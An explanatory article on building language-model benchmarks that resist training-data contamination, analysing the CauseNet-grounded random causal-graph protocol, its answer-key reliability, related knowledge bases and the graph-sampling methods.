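# Building tests that language models have not memorised: random structures filled with facts from real knowledge bases

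## What contamination is and how grounded random structures respond to it

A benchmark is a set of questions with agreed answers that researchers use to measure what a language model can do and to compare it with other models. The measurement depends on the questions being new to the model. Often they are not, because language models learn from vast collections of text, much of it from the web, where most benchmarks are also available. Contamination is the presence of test questions, or of material that reveals their answers, in a model's training data. It tends to raise scores. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that accuracy for some model families fell by up to 13% on a private set of problems that mirrors GSM8K, a popular collection of school mathematics questions.

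One response is to have a program write the test. The program draws a random abstract pattern, such as five points with arrows between them. It then searches a large store of facts for real concepts whose relations match that pattern exactly, and turns them into questions. Li and Russo (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, used this method to test how far language models can help with causal discovery, which means working out which variables cause which others. Their facts come from CauseNet, a graph of causal beliefs that Heindorf, Scholten and colleagues (2020) extracted from web text.

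### Four things the training data may contain

The plainest case is the wording of a test item. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, distinguish exact contamination, where the same item sits in both the training data and the test, from syntactic contamination, where the two differ only by a superficial change such as a synonym, different spacing or an extra opening sentence. Developers filter for such copies, with mixed success. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data, and found at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, copied verbatim. (The Olmo team has since fixed the error.)

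Reworded copies of test items are harder to catch. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the training item is enough to solve the test item, however different the two look. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one such duplicate in the Olmo 3 training data, and so did 76% of the problems from the programming site CodeForces. Standard filters compare strings of characters, and no single method the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) raises the same concern about solution fragments, discussion threads and synthetic data, any of which can lead a model to the right answer even after a developer has deleted the question itself.

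A model can also answer a question it has never seen if its training data contain the fact behind it. *DCR* (2025) gives the example of a model that has read that Kamala Harris lost the 2024 US election. It has in effect read who the 47th president is, even if it has seen none of the test sentence's wording. *From Guidelines to Guarantees* (Lundin, Nakakana and Chabot-Couture, 2025) distinguishes surface-form contamination, where questions appear verbatim in the training data, from relationship-level contamination, where a model has learned the underlying facts. Lundin and colleagues turned a World Health Organization handbook on childhood illness into a graph of conditions, symptoms and treatments, from which a program generates multiple-choice questions. The program varies the child's age, the phrasing and the wrong options. This reduces surface-form contamination, but a model that has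 learned from the handbook or a similar source which treatment belongs to which condition can still answer any rewording. To address this, Lundin and colleagues propose running the same program on guidelines that appeared after the model's training.

Whether a fact the model already knows should count against a test depends on what the test is for. A hospital wants a model that has learned the treatment guidelines, but a researcher testing whether a model can reason its way to an answer has a problem if the model has already memorised that answer. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* that a model that merely remembers established causal facts can still save a scientist time on the familiar part of a new problem.

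Some tests ask for an arrangement of facts, such as a complete causal graph, and the training data may contain the whole arrangement. This is a different failure from the model knowing the facts one by one. If a textbook or software repository lists every arrow of a well-known graph, a model that recognises the graph can reproduce the list without judging any particular pair of variables.

Finally, a program that generates test questions follows a pattern, and a model can become good at that pattern. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) calls this domain-level contamination, where the training examples and the test items come from roughly the same distribution, like two random halves of one benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues tested almost exactly this case by training Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. Accuracy on the other half, of which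 the model had received no duplicates, rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%. In a more realistic mixture, with four duplicates of each chosen item per 10,000 training examples, three models gained about 10 to 11 percentage points on the untouched half relative to clean training, though part of Olmo 3's gap came from a decline in the clean model. Text that resembled the MuSR items only in topic produced no such gain. The effect is not universal, since semantic duplicates barely helped on ZebraLogic, but it is large enough that a benchmark designer should not assume fresh items from an old generator are clean.

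### A five-concept example

The method rests on a few objects that a small example can introduce. A knowledge base, or knowledge graph, is a store of facts in the form of links between named concepts. Suppose that one such store contains, among a great many others, these five links, each meaning "may cause":

- heavy rain → flood
- heavy rain → landslide
- flood → road closure
- landslide → road closure
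- road closure → delivery delay

Together they form a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of points joined by arrows in which no path of arrows returns to its start. Causal graphs usually take this form, with each point standing for a variable and each arrow for a direct effect.

Without the names, the example is a structure in which point A has arrows to B and C, B and C each have an arrow to D, and D has an arrow to E. A program can generate such a structure at random without any knowledge of weather or roads. Grounding starts from the bare structure and gives its points the names of real concepts that the knowledge base links in the same pattern. The five concepts above are one match for this structure, and a large knowledge base may contain many more. Li and Russo report that a single random DAG can have thousands or even millions of matches in CauseNet.

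The answer key follows from the match. Five concepts make twenty ordered pairs, and five of those pairs have an arrow in this example. If the test asks which concepts directly cause which others, those five arrows are the correct answer, and any other arrow is an error. A model that proposes "heavy rain → road closure" loses credit because rain closes roads in the graph only through floods and landslides. Li and Russo's matching rule requires two concepts to have a link in CauseNet if, and only if, the structure has an arrow between the corresponding points. If CauseNet also contained "heavy rain → delivery delay", these five concepts would no longer match the structure.

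A random structure with variables labelled X1 to X5 would be safe from every kind of factual recall, but Li and Russo note that without meaningful names the model could only guess. In this task, it receives only each variable's name and, optionally, a short description, not the observations from which a statistical method would infer the arrows.

### What the method claims

Before such protocols, researchers mostly tested language models on a few standard causal networks. Asia, a teaching example about lung disease from 1988, has eight variables and eight arrows. Sachs, which describes signalling between proteins, has eleven variables and seventeen arrows. Both are in the public repository bnlearn, and papers and tutorials have reproduced them for years. Li and Russo regard a high score on them as weak evidence because the model may be recalling the graph from memory.

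Srivastava and colleagues found that GPT-4 could fill in missing parts of the Asia graph almost perfectly, which suggests it had memorised the graph. They also tested a method that builds a causal graph only by questioning a language model. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of proposed arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found. The method scored 0.93 on Asia and 0.54 on a graph of Alzheimer's disease from a study that appeared after the training cutoff of major models. Memory probably accounts for some of that drop, but how much is unclear. A model could score lower on the Alzheimer's graph even if it had memorised neither, because the Alzheimer's graph is denser, with nineteen arrows among eleven variables, and the five experts behind it disagreed substantially. The final version keeps any arrow that at least two of them supported.

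Grounded random structures are meant to stop language models from reciting whole graphs from memory. Li and Russo argue that when a program picks a pattern at random and fills it with many separate facts, the resulting graph is unlikely to exist anywhere as a unit, so a model is unlikely to have stored it as one. They claim this only for the combination of facts, and accept that many of the individual links in CauseNet may have been in the model's training data.

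That argument is sound, but a model could still score well by recalling individual facts. In the rain example, it could take the twenty pairs one at a time, recall for each whether its training data described a causal link, and assemble a perfect graph that nobody had ever drawn. This is a realistic possibility because CauseNet and much of the model's training data both came from the web. A high score on a grounded random graph is therefore good evidence that the model did not recite a published graph, but much weaker evidence that it reasoned rather than recalled many small facts.

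The protection is also temporary. Li and Russo have published both their generator and the 54 graphs they made with it, so future models may train on those graphs just as earlier models trained on Asia. The generator can draw new graphs, which avoids repeated wording and structures, but its style stays the same from one batch to the next. Chen and colleagues warn that once the output of any rule-based generator is public, it can enter training data and prepare models for later items of the same kind.

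### Contamination resistance

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, offer a standard against which to hold such methods. They begin with an objection to a popular alternative, which is to keep adding questions that postdate a model's training. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has gone on training its model since the official cutoff. New questions also take work to write, and may be harder or easier than the old ones. Musawi and Lu propose instead that a contamination-resistant benchmark should meet four criteria:

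- it assesses certain capabilities of language models;
- it changes over time, so as to prevent contamination and to ensure that contamination brings no advantage;
- it goes on testing the same capabilities at the same level of complexity;
- new items take minimal effort to produce.

Their own example is the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The supply of possible items is endless, so no model could have memorised them all, but the results show that the second criterion is still hard to meet. With ordinary English words and a plain request, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 82% of items exactly right when the shift was three places, 40% when it was six and 34% when it was nine. Musawi and Lu attribute the gap to contamination, since the three-place shift is the common one on the web and the model would have been more familiar with it.

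By these criteria the CauseNet protocol does well on effort, because a program does nearly everything. It does reasonably well on constancy, because the designer can fix the number of points and arrows, although a graph of obscure concepts may still be harder than a graph of familiar ones. It meets only half of the second criterion, because the items change but a model whose training data covered the relevant facts still has an advantage over one whose data did not. The protocol therefore resists one level of contamination, memorisation of the whole structure, but does not strictly satisfy Musawi and Lu's definition.

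Al-Lawati and colleagues have since used "contamination-resistant" in another sense, for a dataset whose questions a model can answer but cannot learn from in training. They propose replacing the text of each published question with some of the internal numbers that a model computes while reading it. A model can continue from those numbers to an answer, but they are not enough for standard training, which needs the text. This would protect the wording of the questions, but a model could still have learned the underlying facts elsewhere.

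### Four combinations of structure and names

A test designer chooses where the structure comes from and, separately, where the names come from. The Alzheimer's graph takes both from the real world, so its novelty depends on its recent date. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) keeps a real web of facts but renames the people and places in it, while *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) generates a fictional population from scratch.

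| | Real names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
| **Real structure** | Alzheimer's graph, from Srivastava and colleagues | SynthWorlds, from Gu and colleagues |
| **Random structure** | CauseNet protocol, from Li and Russo | PhantomWiki, from Gong and colleagues |

The choice of names largely determines what makes an answer correct. With real names, the benchmark usually relies on inherited truth, where an answer counts as correct because it matches what the knowledge base records, or what the experts behind it believe, about the world. Lundin and colleagues write that their questions "inherit their accuracy" from relationships that a clinician encoded. Questions also inherit errors, so one wrong link in the graph makes every question that depends on it unreliable. With invented names, the benchmark can rely on stipulated truth, where an answer is correct because it follows from what the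 test item states. If the item states that David's sister has a son, then David has a nephew, regardless of any facts about the real world.

Stipulating what is true in a test makes the answer key much safer, but limits what the test can show. Srivastava and colleagues accept that tests with wholly novel causal relationships are useful for studying reasoning, but object that they reveal little about how well a model would serve a working scientist, who needs it to be right about real diseases and buses.

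### Three aims in conflict

All of these designs aim for novelty, plausibility and a sound answer key. An item is novel if it, or the combination of facts in it, is new to the model, and plausible if its concepts belong together in one believable scenario. Chen and colleagues propose six criteria for benchmarks that change over time, and two of them are similar to these aims. "Correctness" is agreement between the answer key and the truth, and "collision", which bears on novelty, is the share of items that two separately generated versions have in common. None of the six corresponds to plausibility, perhaps because few generators before the CauseNet protocol had to choose among millions of real-world matches for one abstract pattern.

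The rain example shows why a designer cannot maximise all three. It is plausible because floods, landslides and closed roads appear together in news reports, but this also means a model has probably read the whole chain many times. Five concepts from unrelated fields would be more novel, but no reader could picture a situation that contains them all, and a model could make less use of its knowledge of the world. Plausibility also makes the answer key less reliable. The more closely the concepts belong together, the more likely it is that some unlinked pair is causally related and the knowledge base merely lacks the entry. For example, a flood can undercut a slope and set off a landslide, yet the key above treats that arrow as a mistake. Invented names and stipulated facts would fix the key and ensure novelty, but the test would no longer measure knowledge of real causes, which was its purpose.

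## Choosing a knowledge base that can supply the answer key

A designer who keeps real names in a test needs a knowledge base to supply the answer key. The base must be large enough to contain matches for arbitrary structures, and its links must represent the same relation as the test's arrows. The key marks linked concepts "yes" and unlinked concepts "no", so a missing link can produce a wrong answer. CauseNet is far larger than the alternatives, but its gaps and the loose meaning of its links make the key less reliable.

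### How a program turned web pages into causal links

Heindorf and colleagues began with eight familiar pairs of cause and effect, including smoking and cancer, earthquake and tsunami, and HIV and AIDS. Their program searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both members of a pair and extracted the grammatical pattern that connected them. In "smoking causes cancer", for example, the cause is the subject of the verb and the effect is its object. The program then used these patterns to find new pairs, and used the best supported of those pairs to find new patterns. After two rounds, it had 53 patterns.

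The researchers then applied the 53 patterns to ClueWeb12, a collection of about 733 million English web pages from early 2012. A second program marked where each concept starts and stops, so that "lack of exercise" does not enter the graph as "exercise". On a test set of Wikipedia sentences, only 62% of the concepts it marked were right, and it found 67% of those it should have found. More links came from Wikipedia's text, its lists of causes and symptoms, and its infoboxes, the summary panels beside articles. The lung cancer infobox gives tobacco smoking as a risk factor, which becomes "tobacco smoking → lung cancer". The lists and infoboxes are accurate but yield fewer than 19,000 links, compared with almost 10.9 million from ClueWeb12.

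To join the links into one graph, the program merges two concepts if their names are identical in lower case. This rule wrongly merges "AIDS" the disease with "aids" meaning helpers, and fails to merge "rain" with "rainfall" or "problem" with "problems". Two concepts may therefore lack a link only because the web page that made the claim used a synonym.

CauseNet labels every link "may cause", meaning that, according to some web source, the first concept may have a causal effect on the second, directly or indirectly, under conditions that CauseNet does not record. Heindorf and colleagues call these claimed relations and note that the graph includes the claims that vaccination causes autism and that homosexuality causes HIV. They left out sentences with common negations such as "not" and "didn't", but a sentence about people who doubt a causal claim can still produce a link. Two of the five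 most productive patterns, with 892,908 and 692,666 relations, use the phrase "associated with". CauseNet stores these relations as "may cause" too, although scientists often choose that phrase to report a correlation without claiming a cause.

### What the precision figures measure

CauseNet comes in two versions. The full version has 11,609,890 relations among 12,186,310 concepts, with an estimated precision of 83%. The high-precision version has 197,806 relations among 80,223 concepts, with an estimated precision of 96%. Unlike the full version, it keeps a relation only if at least two different patterns found it.

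That rule makes the test less novel. A claim that web pages phrase in several different ways probably appears many times in a language model's training data, so the links that a designer can trust most are also the ones that a model is most likely to have memorised.

Precision here measures how faithfully the links reflect their source text. The researchers drew 100 links from each part of the graph and checked up to three source sentences for each. A link counted as correct if the sentences contained the causal claim, whether or not the claim was true, so "vaccination → autism" could pass. The 83% may also be too high. Almost all links in the full version came from a single pattern, and the precision of those links was 74% for ClueWeb12 and 79% for Wikipedia text. Weighting each part of the graph by its size gives about 75% overall. With samples of only 100 links, chance could explain the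 difference between this figure and 83%.

A second test came closer to measuring truth. Heindorf and colleagues took 2,169 questions of the form "can A cause B?" from the logs of the search engine Bing. Human annotators had written answers to these questions based on web passages. They answered yes to 1,829 of them, and CauseNet contained the link for only 487 of those, or 27%. It also contained a link for 53 of the 340 questions to which they answered no. The annotators answered yes to 90% of the questions for which CauseNet had a link, but also to most of those for which it had none.

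When Li and Russo describe their protocol, they do not specify which version of CauseNet they used. They call it a large-scale knowledge graph of cause-and-effect relationships from web text, which fits both versions. Heindorf and colleagues offer both for download, along with a small sample. Li and Russo more likely used the high-precision version, which would be much easier to search, but that is a guess. Anyone who builds a benchmark this way should publish the exact file, since the two versions imply very different answer keys.

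### Why the alternatives are too small or the wrong shape

In 2020, Heindorf and colleagues counted the causal relations in other knowledge bases. The volunteer-built ones have probably changed since then, but the counts show why a designer would use text extraction.

| Source | Causal relations | Concepts | Who or what made the links |
|---|---|---|---|
| CauseNet, full | 11,609,890 | 12,186,310 | a program reading web text |
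| CauseNet, high precision | 197,806 | 80,223 | a program reading web text |
| Freebase | 128,766 | 52,487 | volunteers |
| Wikidata | 95,335 | 88,233 | volunteers |
| ConceptNet, English | 21,485 | 16,432 | volunteers |
| Alzheimer's graph | 19 | 11 | five experts |

Wikidata, a general knowledge base that anyone can edit, looks comparable in size to the high-precision CauseNet, but over 80% of Wikidata's causal relations recorded what individual people died of. Such links are useless for most random structures. Thousands of people may share a link with "heart attack", but the base rarely records any further effect of a person's death, so the links form stars and hardly ever chains.

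The rest of Wikidata's causal links have a different limitation. Shirai, Bhattacharjya and Hassanzadeh (2022) collected the pairs of events that Wikidata connects by a causal relation, for use in predicting news events. Most are individual occurrences, which suit a question such as "what led to this war?" but do not work well as variables in a causal graph, because a variable has to be able to take different values. Heavy rain can be a variable because it falls on some days and not on others, whereas a particular earthquake happened once.

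ConceptNet has suitable concepts, since it links everyday words and phrases, but it has few causal links. In the test with Bing questions, it contained the causal relation for just one of the 1,829 questions whose answer was yes. Wikidata contained it for 10 of the 1,108 yes questions that the researchers could connect to its entries.

Graphs drawn by specialists have an important advantage, because a missing arrow ideally means that a specialist considered the link and rejected it. But such graphs are small and few, and a model may have memorised the published ones. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution* (2026) scores its method on five published graphs, on subjects including coma, gait and cerebral palsy. It reports results for the well-known Sachs graph separately because a contamination check suggested a higher risk that the model had seen it. A few fixed graphs also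 cannot supply matches for randomly drawn structures. For those, a designer has to use a knowledge base extracted from text by a program, either CauseNet or a newer one built from recent papers, and accept extraction errors.

### How often the whole key is right

The largest graphs in Li and Russo's benchmark have 15 concepts and 22 links. Suppose that each link in the high-precision CauseNet has a 4% chance of being wrong, and that the errors are independent of one another. The chance that all 22 links are right is then 0.96 multiplied by itself 22 times:

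0.96^22 ≈ 0.41

For the full version, the same calculation gives 0.83^22 ≈ 0.02, so almost every graph of that size would contain at least one wrong link. Both results overestimate the chance that every link is true, because the precision figures count a false claim as correct if a web page made it.

Missing links add a second source of error. Fifteen concepts form 15 × 14 / 2 = 105 unordered pairs. With 22 of them linked, the key treats the other 83 as having no causal arrow. Nobody has measured how many such pairs are causally related. If 2% were, which is purely an assumption, the chance that all 83 are right would be 0.98^83 ≈ 0.19, and the chance of a key with neither kind of error would be about 0.08.

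Smaller graphs do much better. For each size, the table applies the same assumptions to the denser of Li and Russo's two settings.

| Concepts | Links | Unlinked pairs | No wrong link, 96% version | No wrong link, 83% version | No missing link, assumed rate of 2% | No error of either kind, 96% version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 15 | 30 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
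| 15 | 22 | 83 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

These numbers are less of a problem for a test that gives partial credit. On the same assumptions, the average 15-concept key from the high-precision version has about 0.9 wrong links and 1.7 missing ones, so more than 102 of its 105 pairs are correct. The errors matter most near the top of the scale. A model that knew every true cause and effect would score an F1 of about 0.94 against such a key, and about 0.87 against one from the full version. Two models whose true scores were both higher than that would be hard to tell apart.

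The inputs are also uncertain. An estimate of 96% from a sample of 100 is compatible with a true precision from roughly 90% to 98%, which would put the chance that all 22 links are correct between 0.10 and 0.64. With a missing-link rate of 0.5%, the chance that none of the 83 pairs is missing a link rises to 0.66, and at 5% it falls to 0.01. The Bing questions suggest that 2% may be too low. If CauseNet held only 27% of the real relations among a graph's concepts, 22 recorded links would imply about 60 missing ones. That is surely an overestimate for the concepts in a match, since people search for pairs they already suspect are related, and CauseNet could miss a relation because the question worded it differently. But the more closely related the chosen concepts are, the more they resemble the pairs people ask about.

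The errors are probably not independent either. An ambiguous name such as "aids" makes every link to it doubtful, and one poor pattern can repeat the same mistake across thousands of sentences. When errors cluster like this, they fall in fewer graphs, so for a given average error rate, the chance of a perfect set of links would be above 0.41.

Selection probably works in the other direction. The matching program has to find concepts that are unlinked wherever the structure has no arrow, so it favours concepts that the base covers poorly, and those are the most likely to have missing links. Links may also be missing because most of CauseNet's text dates from 2012, so the key may give "no" for a causal relation that researchers established later.

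### "May cause" and "directly causes"

Even a knowledge base with no errors by its own standards could give a wrong answer key, because its links and the test's arrows mean different things. In a causal graph, an arrow from A to B means that A affects B directly, by some route that does not pass through the other variables in the graph. Li and Russo define their arrows this way. CauseNet's links also include indirect effects. Heindorf and colleagues give the example that stress may cause cancer only by making people smoke more, and smoking may cause cancer only by triggering mutations in lung cells.

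Whether an effect is direct depends on which other variables are in the graph. A direct arrow from smoking to cancer is reasonable in a graph that leaves out mutations, but not in one that includes them. A web page that links smoking to cancer wasn't written with a particular set of variables in mind, so we can't tell from the link whether the effect is direct.

The rain example from earlier shows how far this goes. Its five concepts form ten pairs, of which five have a link. Of the other five, four are indirect effects:

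- heavy rain and road closure
- heavy rain and delivery delay
- flood and delivery delay
- landslide and delivery delay

CauseNet's definition would admit all four pairs. If they are absent, it is because no page in the crawl stated them in a form the program could extract, not because anyone judged the effects to be indirect. The key is right about them only because the knowledge base is incomplete. If one page had mentioned that heavy rain closes roads, these concepts would have matched a different structure, with an extra arrow from heavy rain to road closure. The key would then list that effect as direct, even though no one had checked whether rain can close a road other than by causing floods and landslides.

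Li and Russo's prompt makes the mismatch worse. They ask the model for "required" causal directions, which must hold because of logic, timing or a well-established and unavoidable mechanism, and tell it to consider both direct and indirect pathways. A model that followed these instructions on the rain example could list "heavy rain → delivery delay" and lose credit for naming an indirect effect. It might also leave out "heavy rain → landslide", since most heavy rain causes no landslide, and lose credit because the key contains everything that *may* happen. The prompt would fit the key much better if it defined "direct" relative to the listed variables and asked which variables can cause which others.

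### Exact for the data, imperfect for the world

Li and Russo's benchmark also uses the same graph to generate artificial data for testing statistical methods. Their program gives every variable two possible values, assigns random probabilities that respect the arrows, and draws 5,000 observations. The graph is exact for these data because the program generated them from it. The variables' names have no effect on the data, so floods could be rarer after heavy rain. Li and Russo accept such oddities because they score only the presence and direction of arrows, not the size of effects.

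A language model given only the names is graded against the same key but has to answer from its knowledge of the world. It can therefore lose credit for a true arrow that the key lacks, such as the one from flood to landslide. It can also gain credit for a false arrow that the key contains. If the key included "vaccination → autism", a model that repeated the myth would score higher than one that correctly left the arrow out.

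The same answer key is stipulated truth for the statistical method but inherited truth for the language model. This biases any comparison between them, because every error in CauseNet counts against the language model but not the statistical method. Li and Russo's system, which combines the two, is partly protected because it discards an arrow that the language model requires if the data have already given strong evidence that the two variables are independent. A language model on its own has no such correction, so some of its deficit may come from errors in the key.

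### What an audit of older question sets found

Benchmark designers had trouble with answers inherited from knowledge bases well before the CauseNet protocol. In *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) checked by hand more than 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from 16 datasets built on knowledge graphs such as Freebase and Wikidata. On average, only 57% were correct. WebQSP and CWQ, the two datasets most used in this area, were 52% and 49% correct. For most of the others, the team sampled 60 items each, so the individual figures could be off by up to about 13 percentage points, but this would not change the overall finding.

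Some answers were wrong. WebQSP gives "2005" as the answer to where Andy Murray started playing tennis. Others were out of date, such as the one that still lists Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016, as president of Peru. Still others were incomplete. For a question about an American actress known for a film in which she also starred, the listed answers include Lindsay Lohan but not Barbra Streisand or Angelina Jolie. The incomplete answers are the most similar to CauseNet's missing links, because a model loses credit for a correct answer that nobody entered.

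The 57% reflects annotators' mistakes and badly posed questions as well as errors in the knowledge graphs, so it can't be used as a knowledge graph error rate in the calculations above. One badly posed question was about what "George Wilson" does for a living, when several well-known people and characters have that name. Still, the figure shows that a link to a respected knowledge base doesn't guarantee a correct answer key.

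FreebaseQA had the most accurate answer key in the audit, with 98.7% of its sampled answers correct. But a model could largely answer its questions from memory. When Zhang and colleagues put them to GPT-4o without access to any knowledge graph, it answered 90% correctly. CauseNet's two versions show the same conflict between having an accurate key and having questions that a model can't answer from memory.

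To produce better questions, Zhang and colleagues built a generator called KGQAGen. It starts from a topic in Wikidata and collects some of the facts around it. A language model, GPT-4.1, judges whether those facts are enough for a question that needs at least two steps of reasoning, and if not, it suggests where to look next. Once there are enough, the model writes four things together: a question, its answer, the facts that support the answer, and a formal database query that should return the same answer. One such question asks which nominee for the Nobel Peace Prize founded the International Volapük Academy and was born in Oberlauda. (The answer is Johann Martin Schleyer.)

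The program then runs the query on Wikidata. If the result differs from the model's answer, a smaller model may revise the query up to three times. If they still differ, the program discards the question. This check removed 30% of the questions, leaving 10,787 of 15,451. Zhang and colleagues inspected 300 of the remaining questions by hand and found 289 correct, or 96%. Designers can also rerun the queries whenever Wikidata changes, which would catch answers like the one about Peru.

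This is a large improvement, and a CauseNet benchmark could borrow parts of it, especially the rerunning. But, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a query only confirms that the answer agrees with Wikidata, so any error or gap in Wikidata carries over to the answer key. This limit matters more for causal graphs than for most factual questions. A typical KGQAGen question asks for one thing that the base contains, and 84.5% of the questions have a single answer. A 15-concept causal graph relies on 83 links being absent from the base, and no query on the same base can show whether those links are false or merely missing. The two 96% figures are also not comparable, because KGQAGen's is for complete questions and CauseNet's is for single links, of which the largest graphs need 22.

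### Inherited and stipulated truth compared

A stipulated answer key avoids nearly all of these problems. A program can verify the answer from the item alone, and the answer never goes out of date. The remaining risks are bugs in the generator and ambiguous sentences, and the designer can fix both.

Test designers can also deal with gaps in a knowledge base by stipulation. Database designers distinguish a closed world, in which anything not on the list is false, from an open world, in which it is unknown. A test item can make its own world closed by stating that the listed causes are the only ones. CauseNet describes an open world, so the lack of an entry linking floods and landslides doesn't show whether one causes the other, but Li and Russo's answer key treats CauseNet as closed.

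A model that contradicts a stipulated answer is wrong, but when it contradicts an inherited answer, either the model or the key may be wrong. Errors in 2% or 3% of the key matter little while a model gets a fifth of the pairs wrong. Once models improve enough to make fewer mistakes than the key, most disagreements will come from errors in the key, and a higher score may only mean that a model shares more of the web's misconceptions.

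Testing whether a model is right about the real world still requires inherited truth, but a designer can combine it with stipulation by keeping real names and stating the relevant facts in the item. Zhang and colleagues did this when they gave GPT-4o the supporting facts along with each KGQAGen question. With differently worded answers counted as correct, the model's accuracy rose from 54% to 85%. The gain shows how much of the original difficulty lay in knowing or finding the facts. In causal discovery, however, the relevant facts are the arrows of the graph, so stating them would reveal the answer. An item could list some of the arrows and ask about their consequences, such as whether closing a road could cause a flood, but it would then test reasoning about a given graph rather than the ability to discover one.

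For causal discovery from names, the practical course is to keep the inherited key and correct it. CauseNet stores the source of every link, including the original sentence for links from running text, so a reviewer can check what a page claimed. By their nominal settings, Li and Russo's 54 graphs contain 666 links and 2,214 unlinked pairs. At the rates assumed above, about 27 of the links would be wrong if they came from the high-precision version, or about 113 if they came from the full one, and about 44 of the unlinked pairs would have a real relation that the key omits. Checking all 2,880 pairs would be a modest amount of work, less than three times as many judgements as Zhang and colleagues made in their audit, although each would need some knowledge of the subject and a clear rule about what counts as direct. Where reviewers could not agree, the designer could leave the pair out of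 the scoring.

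## Drawing the random structure

Once a designer has a knowledge base, they need a structure to look for in it. Li and Russo use three random procedures so that their benchmark contains more than one type of graph. All three always produce a DAG, but each produces some patterns more often than others, and two of them can never produce certain patterns that matter in causal reasoning.

### Three ways to draw a graph

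The Erdős–Rényi method gives every pair of points the same chance of being linked. To draw a graph with five points and seven links, the program picks seven of the ten possible pairs at random. It then puts the points in a random order and turns each link into an arrow from the earlier point to the later one. Because every arrow runs forward in this order, no path can return to its start.

This method does not guarantee a connected graph. With ten points and ten links, about 72% of the graphs drawn have two or more separate parts, which makes for an odd causal scenario.

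The scale-free method produces graphs in which a few points have many links and most have few. The program starts with one point and adds the others one at a time. It draws a fixed number of arrows from each new point to older points, and is more likely to choose those that already receive many. In the routine described on RDocumentation, an online software manual, the chance of choosing an older point is by default proportional to one plus the number of arrows it already receives.

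Li and Russo wrote the third method themselves. They call it the lower-triangle method, after the half of a table that the program fills in. The program numbers the points and allows arrows only from lower numbers to higher ones. It gives every point after the first one random parent, meaning an earlier point with an arrow to it, and then places the remaining links at random in the positions still empty. For five points and seven links, a run could go like this:

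1. Point 2 gets point 1 as its parent, the only choice.
2. Point 3 can get point 1 or 2. The program draws 1.
3. Point 4 can get point 1, 2 or 3. The program draws 2.
4. Point 5 can get any of the other four. The program draws 4.
5. Three links remain, and six positions are empty: 1→4, 1→5, 2→3, 2→5, 3→4 and 3→5. The program draws 3→4, 2→3 and 1→5.

Without the last two arrows, this is the structure of the rain example, with heavy rain as point 1 and the delivery delay as point 5.

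The first stage can go 24 ways and the second 20, which makes 480 possible runs, but they produce only 76 different numbered graphs. Eight of the runs lead to the graph above, but only four lead to any given graph in which point 5 has four parents and points 2 to 4 have one each. The method is therefore more likely to produce graphs that spread the parents evenly.

A stricter limit is that the lower-triangle method can only draw graphs with exactly one root cause. Point 1 is the only point without a parent, so it directly or indirectly affects every other point. The method therefore cannot draw Li and Russo's own introductory example of a causal graph, in which education and race are two root causes that separately influence a person's occupation.

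Three points with two links are enough to compare the methods. They can form a fork, where one cause has two effects, a chain, where the first point affects the third through the second, or a collider, where two causes share an effect. The chance of each follows from the procedures:

| Method | Fork | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős–Rényi | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Scale-free | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
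| Lower triangle | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Equal chance for each of the 12 labelled graphs | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The scale-free row assumes that Li and Russo kept the arrow directions from the code they adapted. That code comes from NOTEARS, a causal discovery program, and the software package causalexplain includes a copy.

None of the three methods matches the last row. An even spread may be too strict a requirement, and in *CausalProfiler*, Panayiotou, Poinsot and colleagues (2025) aim only for coverage. For models with discrete variables, their generator of artificial causal datasets can give every dataset in a chosen class some chance of appearing, though not an equal one. They warn that some types remain unlikely unless the user asks for them, and advise users to check which types a batch lacks. Only the Erdős–Rényi part of Li and Russo's benchmark gives every arrangement of a given number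 of links some chance of appearing.

### The grid of 54 graphs

Li and Russo made 54 graphs, one for each combination of three sizes, two densities, three sampling methods and three rules for choosing among the matches. The simplest rule takes the first match the search finds. The others give priority to concepts with few links in CauseNet or concepts that score well on plausibility.

| Points | Pairs | Links requested | Share of pairs with a link | Links in the scale-free graphs |
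|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 or 7 | 50% or 70% | 4 or 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 10 or 15 | 22% or 33% | 9 or 17 |
| 15 | 105 | 15 or 22 | 14% or 21% | 14 or 14 |

The last column differs from the requested number of links because the NOTEARS code divides that number by the number of points and rounds the result to decide how many links each new point gets. With five points, requesting seven links gives 1.4, which rounds to one, and requesting five gives exactly one. The first point has no older point to link to, so both settings produce four links.

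Li and Russo mention that the Erdős–Rényi and scale-free code can return slightly different numbers of points and links from those requested, and their results show that the rounding affected the benchmark. NOTEARS-MLP, one of the statistical methods they tested, proposed almost no arrows, so its error count is close to the number of arrows in the true graph. On the scale-free graphs it averaged 4.0, 13.0 and 14.0 errors for the three sizes, exactly the numbers of arrows expected from the code. On the other two types it averaged about 6.0, 12.5 and 18.5 errors, which are the averages of the requested numbers of arrows.

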